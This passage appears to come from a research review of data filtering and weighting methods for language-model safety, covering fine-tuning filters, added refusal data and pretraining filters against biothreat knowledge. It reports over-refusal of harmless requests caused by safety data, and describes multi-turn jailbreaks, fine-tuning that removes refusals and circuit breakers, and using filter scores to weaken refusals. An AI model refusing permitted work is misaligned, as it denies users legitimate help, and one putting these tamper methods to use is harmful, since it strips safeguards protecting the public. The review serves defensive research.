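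Removing 40% of the data eliminated the benefit. One possible reason is that the filter also deletes refusals. Even when set to remove only 20% of the data, it removed about 40% of each of two safety datasets within Tulu 3, including a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. A developer using this kind of filter would have to find a suitable fraction by trial and error, and the best fraction may differ between datasets.

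Zhang and colleagues found a content judge more useful on Dolly. They used Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated most unsafe gave an attack success rate of 82.5%, not far below the 91% for DataShield's selection. Dolly is less harmless than its reputation suggests, and one answer explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school. But training on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated safest still gave a rate of 66.75%, compared with 2% for those DataShield rated safest. Llama Guard could find dangerous examples, but its safe ratings were little evidence that the other examples were safe to train on.

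### Other models and other reference sets

Scores from one model often help select training data for another. He et al. used Llama 2 7B to choose 100 Alpaca examples, then trained other models on them. When the examples were chosen by representation matching, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. SafeTulu's scores came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and helped one with 8 billion. Scores don't always transfer, though. In a test on emergent misalignment, Reddy et al. found that gradients from one model failed to link the training data to another model's harmful replies.

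The largest models in these filtering experiments had about 70 billion parameters, and two of the three models above 8 billion hardly benefited. These models are small and old compared with today's leading models, so it remains unknown whether filtering works for those.

The choice of reference set strongly affects the results. When He and colleagues replaced their ten examples about illegal activities with ten about hate speech, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. The selected examples also included more math and unit conversions and fewer lists. In another test, using five reference examples instead of ten reduced the rate from 54.8% to 17.1%. Reddy and colleagues used far more examples, but they didn't try a second reference set. The reference set for LARF covers roughly the same kinds of harm as the tests, so its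 results provide little evidence about harms that a developer hasn't thought to include.

The methods also disagree about what dangerous examples look like:

- The gradient score of He and colleagues picked out lists and math.
- LARF and DataShield favored long answers. In Alpaca, the 1,000 examples that LARF ranked as riskiest for Llama 3.1 averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset.
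- SafeTulu's filter removed examples that were clearly shorter than the rest in six of eleven major parts of Tulu 3. It more often removed simple coding tasks, arithmetic in story form, and math solutions in which a piece of code had failed to run.

Some of this disagreement must come from differences between the datasets. Still, a developer can't replace these scores with a simple rule such as "remove the lists". Reddy and colleagues call their patterns only suggestive, since they did not test the effect of removing each kind of example separately.

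### Other attacks and longer training

SafeTulu helped less against a second attack, ActorBreaker, which starts with innocent questions and gradually leads the conversation toward a harmful one. The attack's success rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen, from 42.7% to 39.7% for Llama 3.2, from 47.0% to 43.3% for Olmo, and from 41.7% to 37.7% for the 8B model. GCG's success rate against the 8B model was only 7%, so a model can resist one attack well and still be seriously vulnerable to another. Reddy and colleagues did not report results for harmful requests without an attack, so their figures aren't comparable with those for LARF or DataShield, which were measured on such requests.

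A filter also protects a model only if the trainer uses it. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can skip the filter, or use the filter's scores to find harmless-looking examples that weaken the model's refusals. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on filtered data still refuses harmful requests after another round of fine-tuning.

The experiments also did not test whether the benefit of filtering lasts through long training. Those with LARF and DataShield used three passes over the data. Reddy et al. trained for 2,297 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. That allows at most about 640 tokens for every example in Tulu 3, so they probably made about one pass. He et al. compared one pass with five, but only for small sets of selected examples. Training on their highest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 48.8% after one pass and 54.8% after five,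 so most of the damage happened in the first pass.

The theory for classifiers gives some reason to expect the benefit to last, since further training never pushes the model to fit a removed example. But the examples that remain can also weaken refusals, as the results on Dolly show, and longer training gives them more time to do so. The scores may also become less accurate, because they describe the effect of a training step on the model as it was before fine-tuning.

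The most direct test would compare removing the risky examples with giving them a small positive weight, and would continue training until the model fits all its data. If language models behave like the classifiers, the two versions should be about equally safe at first, but only the one trained without the risky examples should stay safe. None of the five research teams ran this test.

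## Fine-tuning experiments that add or upweight safety examples

A developer can add safety examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, to a user's data instead of removing risky examples from it. The theory for classifiers suggests that adding examples could have a lasting effect, because the model has to fit each new one, while the effect of giving existing examples more weight should fade.

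Researchers have tried two ways to choose which examples to add or upweight. In the first, they select safety examples by their content or by how the model responds to them. In the second, they learn a weight for each example based on how that example affects the model's loss on a set of safe answers.

### Choosing safety examples by content

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three passes on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a public pool of 2,483.

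They first sorted the pool into four types, depending on whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Not all the examples were good; one answers a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky with "No, robbery is illegal". When the researchers added 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests improved safety the most. Their main method therefore uses only these refusals and draws equally from each category of harm.

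The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to attack prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public safety test. Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals of harmful requests, balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

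Careful selection helped most with 100 or 150 examples, where it lowered the rate by about seven points. But the number of examples mattered more. A random 250 worked better than a carefully chosen 150. (The paper's abstract describes the added data as 0.05% of the total, but even 50 examples are 0.25% of 20,000.)

"Llama 2 7B" refers to the version without safety fine-tuning. If Pham and colleagues used that version, their safety examples mostly taught the model to refuse, and the results are weaker evidence about preserving refusals a model has already learned. However, selection also helped a safety-trained version of Llama 3. With 100 safety examples, its average harmfulness on a 0-to-4 scale was 0.70 with selection and 0.83 without.

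### Choosing safety examples by the model's response

A model may learn little from a refusal it would have given anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on three models in *DataRx*. (The same team developed DataShield, one of the filters in the previous section.) They divided harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Fine-tuning on the requests the model had answered made it safer than fine-tuning on those it had refused. This fits the theory, in which examples the model already predicts well have little influence.

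DataRx turns this comparison into a score. Like LARF, it compares activations: the refusal score R of an answer is its similarity to refusals minus its similarity to harmful answers, averaged over all layers. Each safety example then gets the score

R(answer in the safety dataset) − R(model's own answer)

For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, a difference of 0.24. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the model's own refusal was already firmer than the dataset's, so the difference was −0.02. DataRx would pick the first example and skip the second.

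Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one pass on seven tasks, including math, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 in total, from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests. The "balanced refusals" come from Pham and colleagues' method.

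| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

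Fine-tuning on random examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, made all three models less safe. Some of its answers comply with harmful requests, including one about slipping an insect into someone's food. Choosing a better dataset helped more than choosing better examples from BeaverTails. For all three models, random examples from Aegis either beat DataRx's selection from BeaverTails or came within two points of it.

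The comparison with random selection also overstates DataRx's advantage, because DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful requests. The balanced refusals are a fairer baseline. DataRx beat them by 9 to 14 points on BeaverTails but by only 1 to 3 points on Aegis.

Adding safety data usually changed task accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The largest drop was for Mistral on GSM8K, from 54.4% to 51.2%. These figures may be unreliable, however. For Llama and Qwen, the reported accuracy with DataRx is identical on six of the seven tasks whether the safety data came from BeaverTails or Aegis, which suggests a copying error. Another table in the paper also gives different attack success rates for Llama with DataRx, 17.2% on BeaverTails and 5.5% on Aegis.

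### Too many refusals

Adding more safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. Both teams measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. As Pham and colleagues added safety examples, these refusals rose noticeably, while the safety benefit leveled off. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples lowered the attack success rate by less than two points.

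Over-refusal rose even when all the added examples were refusals of harmful requests, so mislabeled data can't be the only cause. More likely, the model learned a spurious correlation between alarming words and refusals. Adding harmless requests that use similar words, paired with helpful answers, might prevent this, but Pham and colleagues left mixing different types of examples to future work.

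Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the amount of safety data added to GSM8K. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. With Aegis, adding more safety data sometimes raised the attack success rate again, possibly because the model had overfitted to the kinds of harm in the selected examples.

Of the five methods in this section, only these two came with a test for over-refusal.

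### Learning weights with two nested loops

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for each example in the user's data. An inner loop trains the model on the weighted data, and an outer loop adjusts the weights so that the resulting model has a low loss on a separate safe dataset. This is called bilevel optimization. Written out, the outer loop looks for the weights w that minimize

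L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimizes Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

SEAL updates the data weights and the model together, because fully training a model for every change in the weights would take far too long. It keeps two copies of the model. One trains on both the safe data and the weighted user data, and the other trains only on the user data. If a user's example has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 0.5 in the second, learning the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. SEAL raises the weight if the first copy has the lower loss.

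Shen and colleagues' main experiments used a version that needs less compute because it omits the second copy. This version assumes that a large model could fit every user example almost perfectly, whatever the weights, so the second copy's losses would all be near zero. Each example's weight then falls in proportion to its loss in the first copy. Safe data made up more than 90% of the first copy's training objective in these experiments, so SEAL roughly ranked the user's examples by how well a model trained on safe data predicted them.

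In the final training, SEAL uses only the top-ranked examples, usually 80%, and weights them equally, so it is in effect a filter.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. The unsafe examples made up about 20% of the data, the same share that SEAL removed. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. On harmful requests, the SEAL version of Llama 3 8B won 69.3% of comparisons, while a version trained on a random 80% of the data won 56.3%. For Merlinite 7B, the figures were 61.5% and 50.0%. On ordinary instructions, SEAL did slightly better than random removal for both models. Adding safety examples equal to about 3% of the data that SEAL kept raised Llama's win rate on harmful requests to 77.3%.

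These win rates don't measure attack success rates. GPT-4 may rate one refusal above another, so a model's win rate can rise even if it refuses no more often.

Much of the benefit can also come from training on less data. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the examples for Merlinite, SEAL's selection raised the safety win rate by about 14 points over training on everything, and random selection raised it by 15. SEAL beat random selection only when they kept more of the data. With 80% kept, SEAL gained 16 to 19 points, compared with 5 for random selection. When the user's data contained no openly unsafe examples, SEAL did no better than random selection on the harmful requests (52.6% against 53.5%), so it seems to work mainly by removing openly unsafe examples.

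### Weighting the safety examples themselves

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, apply a similar method to safety examples. They consider a company that trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data, some of which may be harmful. The aim is to find the safety examples whose effect best survives this. Each round of the method has three steps:

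1. Starting from a model with brief safety training, take one training step on a few safety examples with their current weights.
2. Take a small step toward giving harmful answers, to imitate a customer's harmful fine-tuning.
3. Measure the loss on safe answers, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The weights come from a softmax, so they are all positive and add up to 1. As in SEAL, they serve only to rank the examples. Liu and colleagues kept 5,000 of 11,604 safety examples from BeaverTails and trained Llama 2 7B on them, unweighted, for 20 passes. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 customer examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K.

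After this, the model gave unsafe answers to 61.3% of harmful requests, compared with 65.1% when using a random 5,000 safety examples and 62.5% when using all 11,604. Accuracy on GSM8K was about one point higher with Pharmacist's selection, at 13.6%. On two other models, the rate of unsafe answers was 2.7 and 4.0 points lower with Pharmacist's selection than with a random one, but slightly higher than with all the data. On one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, math accuracy was also about four points lower than with random selection.

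The benefit is small compared with the effect of the method's own settings. For instance, changing the size of the simulated harmful step moved the share of unsafe answers between 61.3% and 66.3%, with no clear pattern. The choice of dataset again mattered far more. With a different set of refusals, the share fell to 21.4% for Pharmacist's selection and 26.5% for a random one, but both rose above 50% when 30% of the customer's data was harmful.

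### Pulling toward safe data and pushing away from harmful data

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduced a method called Safety Optimal Transport (SOT). Optimal transport measures the distance between two collections by the least movement needed to turn one into the other, where movement is the amount moved times the distance it travels. In SOT, the amounts are the weights on the user's examples, and the distance between two examples depends on how similar their activations are in the model's last layer.

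SOT chooses the weights to minimize

½ · (distance to the safe set) − ½ · (distance to the harmful set)

In the simplest case, there is one safe and one harmful reference example. A recipe in the user's data might be at distance 0.2 from the safe example and 0.8 from the harmful one, while a shoplifting guide might be at distances 0.7 and 0.1. Each unit of weight adds −0.3 to the total if placed on the recipe and +0.3 if placed on the guide, so SOT moves weight to the recipe. With many reference examples, each must receive an equal share of the weight, which makes SOT less likely to put all the weight on a few user examples.

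In the experiments, SOT removed the 20% of examples with the lowest weights, then made two weighted passes over the rest. The user's data had 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The safe set had only 50 examples, from the same task as the user's data, and the harmful set had 5,000.

On news classification, Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful replies fell from 29.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 5.4%, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.9%. For Qwen3 8B, harmful replies fell from 62.6% to 23.9%, and accuracy fell by about one point. For Gemma 3 4B, harmful replies fell from 68.3% to 13.3%, but accuracy fell more than for the other two models, from 89.9% to 81.8%.

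SOT may be learning what the task looks like more than what is safe. When general safe answers replaced the 50 task examples, 54.3% of Llama's replies were harmful after fine-tuning on general instructions, compared with 42.6% with no protection. An older method that only compares word frequencies reduced harmful replies to 23.5%, close to SOT's 19.7%. The harmful examples in these tests came from a different dataset than the task, so they may have been easy to spot by style. Harmful examples written in the style of the task would be a harder test.

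### What the weights contribute

The SOT experiments are the only ones of the five to compare weighting with removal directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on general instructions, the results were:

| Training data | Harmful replies | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, equal weights | 42.6% | 3.76 |
| All examples, learned weights | 37.7% | 3.75 |
| Random 20% removed, equal weights | 36.0% | 3.75 |
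| Lowest-weighted 20% removed, equal weights | 20.5% | 3.83 |
| Lowest-weighted 20% removed, learned weights | 19.7% | 3.90 |

Nearly all the benefit came from removing examples. Applying learned weights to the full dataset did no better than removing a random fifth of it. Adding weights after removal lowered the rate of harmful replies by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test requests.

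This result probably occurred because the weights were too similar, even though the theory also predicts it. Harmful examples had an average weight of 0.77 and safe ones 1.01, so weighting reduced the harmful share only from 10% to about 8%, whereas removal eliminated almost all the harmful examples. A fair comparison would give the lowest-ranked examples a much smaller weight, such as 0.01. With only two passes over the data, that might work almost as well as removing them.

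The less compute-intensive version of SEAL is more closely related to the theory. If its assumption of a near-perfect fit held exactly, all choices of positive weights would be equally good for the outer loop. SEAL can still produce a useful ranking because its training stops long before reaching such a fit, and the benefit can last because SEAL then removes the low-ranked examples.

Shen et al. and Liu et al. compared their selections with random selections of the same size, but neither team trained a final model with the learned weights. Their results therefore support using weights to decide what to remove, but do not test weighted training. None of the five teams compared weighted and unweighted training over different numbers of passes, so their experiments do not test the predicted fading.

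The experiments with added examples lack a similar control. When Pham and colleagues increased the number of balanced refusals from 50 to 500, the attack success rate fell from 46.9% to 7.8%. The larger set covered more kinds of requests, but it also gave refusals ten times as much total weight. Training on the original 50 with a weight of ten would separate the two effects. According to the theory, the benefit of the extra weight would fade in long training, while the benefit of the extra examples would last.

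## Pretraining experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

The fine-tuning experiments changed whether a model refuses harmful requests, but left its knowledge in place. Researchers filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. To measure the effect, they have to train at least two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. This is expensive, and few teams have published such comparisons.

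### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the most detailed comparisons. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to train models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. As a proxy for this knowledge, they used specialized biology that is related to it but fairly harmless in itself.

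Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make the list, the researchers had a language model extract terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labeled as relevant, and kept those that were much less common in general biology papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks. This step needs little compute and cleared about 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents.

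The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that judges whether a flagged document contains relevant material. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labeled documents. Building both stages and running them on all the data took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train one model.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text. The weak filter is identical in the main part but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%.

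They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they replaced the removed documents with other text, so all the models got the same amount of training.

### Effects on knowledge and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues measured biothreat-related knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four answer choices per question. A model can do well on this test without knowing much biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, which left 868.

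They also used a version that doesn't list the options. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat-related, options listed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat-related, options not listed | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
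| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the test didn't list the answer options. With the options listed, the filters removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Some of the remaining advantage may come from real knowledge, and some from skill at guessing. The strong-filter model still got 49% of the 405 dropped questions right.

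The filters did little harm to general ability. The weak-filter model scored higher on average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the gain came from a single test, which asks for the last word of a passage. Differences of a point or two between the filters could be due to chance, since the researchers released only one model for each combination of filters.

Filtering out biology text could also have left the models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 such questions from other fields. Both improved by about two points on the biothreat test, so the gap between them stayed the same.

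### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining to train the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. Before any tampering, the two safeguards worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the test listed the answer options, and filtering did slightly better when it didn't.

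Further training undid circuit breaking more easily than it undid filtering. The researchers fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the work, *Deep Ignorance*. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a little of this training. Other safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

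Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gave a similar result. It did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats, but it quickly made circuit breaking stop working. A customer who adapts a model for a harmless purpose could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident, but would probably not undo the effect of filtering.

The longest test stopped at 10,000 steps, so we don't know when the filter's protection would run out. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of that length costs about $50 in computing time. Getting suitable data may be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.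 Nobody has measured how data quality affects the result, so it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the released models in short training runs and disputed that the missing data explains the models' resistance to tampering.

### Missing and suppressed knowledge

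In theory, removed knowledge should come back more slowly than suppressed knowledge, because a model that has never seen a fact has to learn it from scratch. A model that was only trained not to state the fact may still store it.

A toy model with two parameters illustrates the difference between suppressing knowledge and never learning it. Suppose the model's answer to a question is u·v, where u stands for stored knowledge and v for the connection between that knowledge and the output. The correct answer is 1. If the knowledge is suppressed, u is 1 and v is 0, so the model answers 0. If the model never learned it, u and v might both have small starting values of 0.01, so the model answers 0.0001, which is practically the same.

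Suppose both models are then trained on the correct answer with squared loss. Each step changes v in proportion to u and u in proportion to v. With a step size of 0.01, the model with suppressed knowledge reaches an answer of 0.9 after about 150 steps, while the other takes about 570. The gap could be larger or smaller in a real model. For example, a model that lacks a certain fact may still have learned a lot of related biology, which makes the fact easier to learn.

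Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the idea on language models with 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a new model from random parameters to copy the same outputs.

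When the researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the others learned it. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. A model can therefore behave well on every test and still store the knowledge, but training a new model to copy only that behavior seems to transfer little of it.

As an alternative to filtering, a developer can suppress unwanted knowledge in an existing model (unlearning) and then train a new model on its outputs (distillation). Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, on Korean and on arithmetic. In the arithmetic task, they aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

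The distilled models relearned the removed skill more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit depended on how well the unlearning had worked. For arithmetic, the best unlearning method left 80% accuracy on the skills to be kept and 1.3% on those to be removed. Another method left 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less there.

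Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing power. In a version that takes less, the researchers damaged the suppressed model by adding random noise to its parameters, then repaired it through distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing power. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document. However, the models were very small, and a language or a type of arithmetic is much easier to separate from other knowledge than dangerous biology. Lee and colleagues report that the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

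### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

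This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model's help. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the limitation can be useful, because the developer could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

Circuit breaking did prevent models from using such information in the prompt, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model, even with both safeguards, withstood further training combined with supplied information.

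The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about biothreats, hoping this would make the correct facts harder to learn later. This may have made later training slightly less effective, but it often raised the models' scores on the biothreat test. They suspect that exposure to biology-like text helped the models guess.

### Results from other teams

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a pair of models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly,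 and the math results were noisy. The team did not test whether the effect survives further training.

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that the effect grew with model size. They measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/30 of the computing power used to train the filtered model when they removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 when they removed individual medical words and phrases.

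Removing words and phrases also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. A model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who combines a document filter with refusal training should therefore check for over-refusal.

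In their tests of further training, filtering whole documents was only slightly better than unlearning. In the largest model, undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing the removal of words and phrases took 13 times as many. The large advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for a document filter may therefore depend on the subject, the measure or the safeguard they compared it with.

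Two studies from late 2026 confirm that filtering works but find that it is cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Filtering made the models worse on virus proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

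Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and counted how many tokens of medical text each model then had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested a method that filters out these documents and, once every 50 training steps, takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of them. In the earlier formula, filtering gives a document a weight of zero, while this method occasionally gives it a negative weight.

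| Method | Tokens to catch up, 113 million parameters | Tokens to catch up, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Documents removed, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Medical words and phrases removed | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Documents removed, with negative steps | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The first row and the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* come from studies that measured different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A model can probably get better at predicting medical text just by adapting to its style and vocabulary, long before it learns the facts tested on an exam. The models also differed greatly in size and training.

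The negative steps had little effect on general text but made the largest model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did. Even with these steps, the model caught up after training on only 0.01% as many tokens as in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and did not test any dangerous subject.

It's unclear how these results would change in much larger models. Larger protein models took more resources to restore, while the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering in the medical models stayed about the same or fell slightly as the models grew. The largest language models in any of these comparisons had 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering might eventually shrink, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

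### What a filter misses

A filter can fail because it misses relevant documents, or because the remaining text contains enough clues to infer the removed information. If a developer deletes every page that gives a train's arrival time, a model could still calculate it from the departure time and the duration of the journey. Similarly, in the linear theory, deleting eight of nine copies of an example leaves the final classifier unchanged.

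Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. Their filter for words and phrases probably worked better than a document filter because it could remove a medical sentence from an otherwise unrelated page. A document filter has to either keep the whole page, including the medical sentence, or remove all of it.

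Redundancy also differs between topics. When Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their largest filtered protein model predicts the effects of mutations, its performance fell mostly on one family of viruses. Performance on some other families hardly changed, although the filter had removed those too. The model may have learned enough about them from other proteins.

Missed documents are hard to rule out in a very large dataset. The list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of relevant documents in a test. If 1% of the 410 million pretraining documents were relevant, missing 2% of those would leave about 82,000 in the dataset, more than three times the number of papers in the experts' collection. The true share missed could be higher, because the test consisted mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and relevant information in a forum post or a foreign language may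 not contain the listed terms.

The same list also removed a lot of harmless text. The strong filter removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents. When the researchers ran the classifier on the documents the list had flagged, it rated documents equal to only 0.94% of the total as more likely relevant than not. By this measure, about eight in nine of the removed documents were probably harmless. General test scores barely fell, which suggests that a model can lose a good deal of useful text without much damage. EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

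A classifier's test results may be a poor guide to how well it filters pretraining data. Anthropic's most accurate classifier, a large model given written instructions, scored 0.96 on a combined measure of missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all the data, so Chen and colleagues tried using it as a second check after the small one. Filtering with both slightly raised the pretrained model's score on dangerous questions, while filtering with the small classifier alone lowered it. The team suspects that the classifiers' test documents, which a language model had written, were too different from real pretraining text.

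Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it also makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. Errors do more harm with Glarou and Jaggi's negative steps, since these may train the model against harmless text the classifier has mislabeled.

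### What developers report about released models

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed leading developers' statements about safety filtering in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. EleutherAI makes the same criticism and cites the model card for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as an example. Chen and colleagues describe their filter in more detail but don't say whether Anthropic has used it in a released model.

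The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, describes the filtering mentioned earlier and also reports that the finished model declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures measure refusal and over-refusal, so they can't show how much dangerous knowledge the model has or how removing text affected its behavior.

A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't by itself show that filtering worked, either. Anthropic's filter lowered the score on WMDP by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the score on its version of the test by 7.6 points, from 43.0% to 35.4%. Anthropic's filtered model had the lower score even though its filter made less difference. Without an unfiltered model for comparison, a low score could also mean that the model is weak in general or that it refuses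 to answer.

According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded many virus proteins from its training data and showed that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses through further training. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is impossible to say how much of the filter's effect they reversed.

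Training a second, unfiltered version of a leading model for comparison would be expensive. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, and its developers trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Computing power is usually estimated by multiplying the parameters in use by the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a second version of Beam would take about 150 times as much as one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer could instead train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and publish the difference between them along with the share of text removed. This would give outsiders some evidence of what the filter does, though they would still have to guess how the effect changes with model size.

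## Pretraining experiments that filter or upweight text to change conduct

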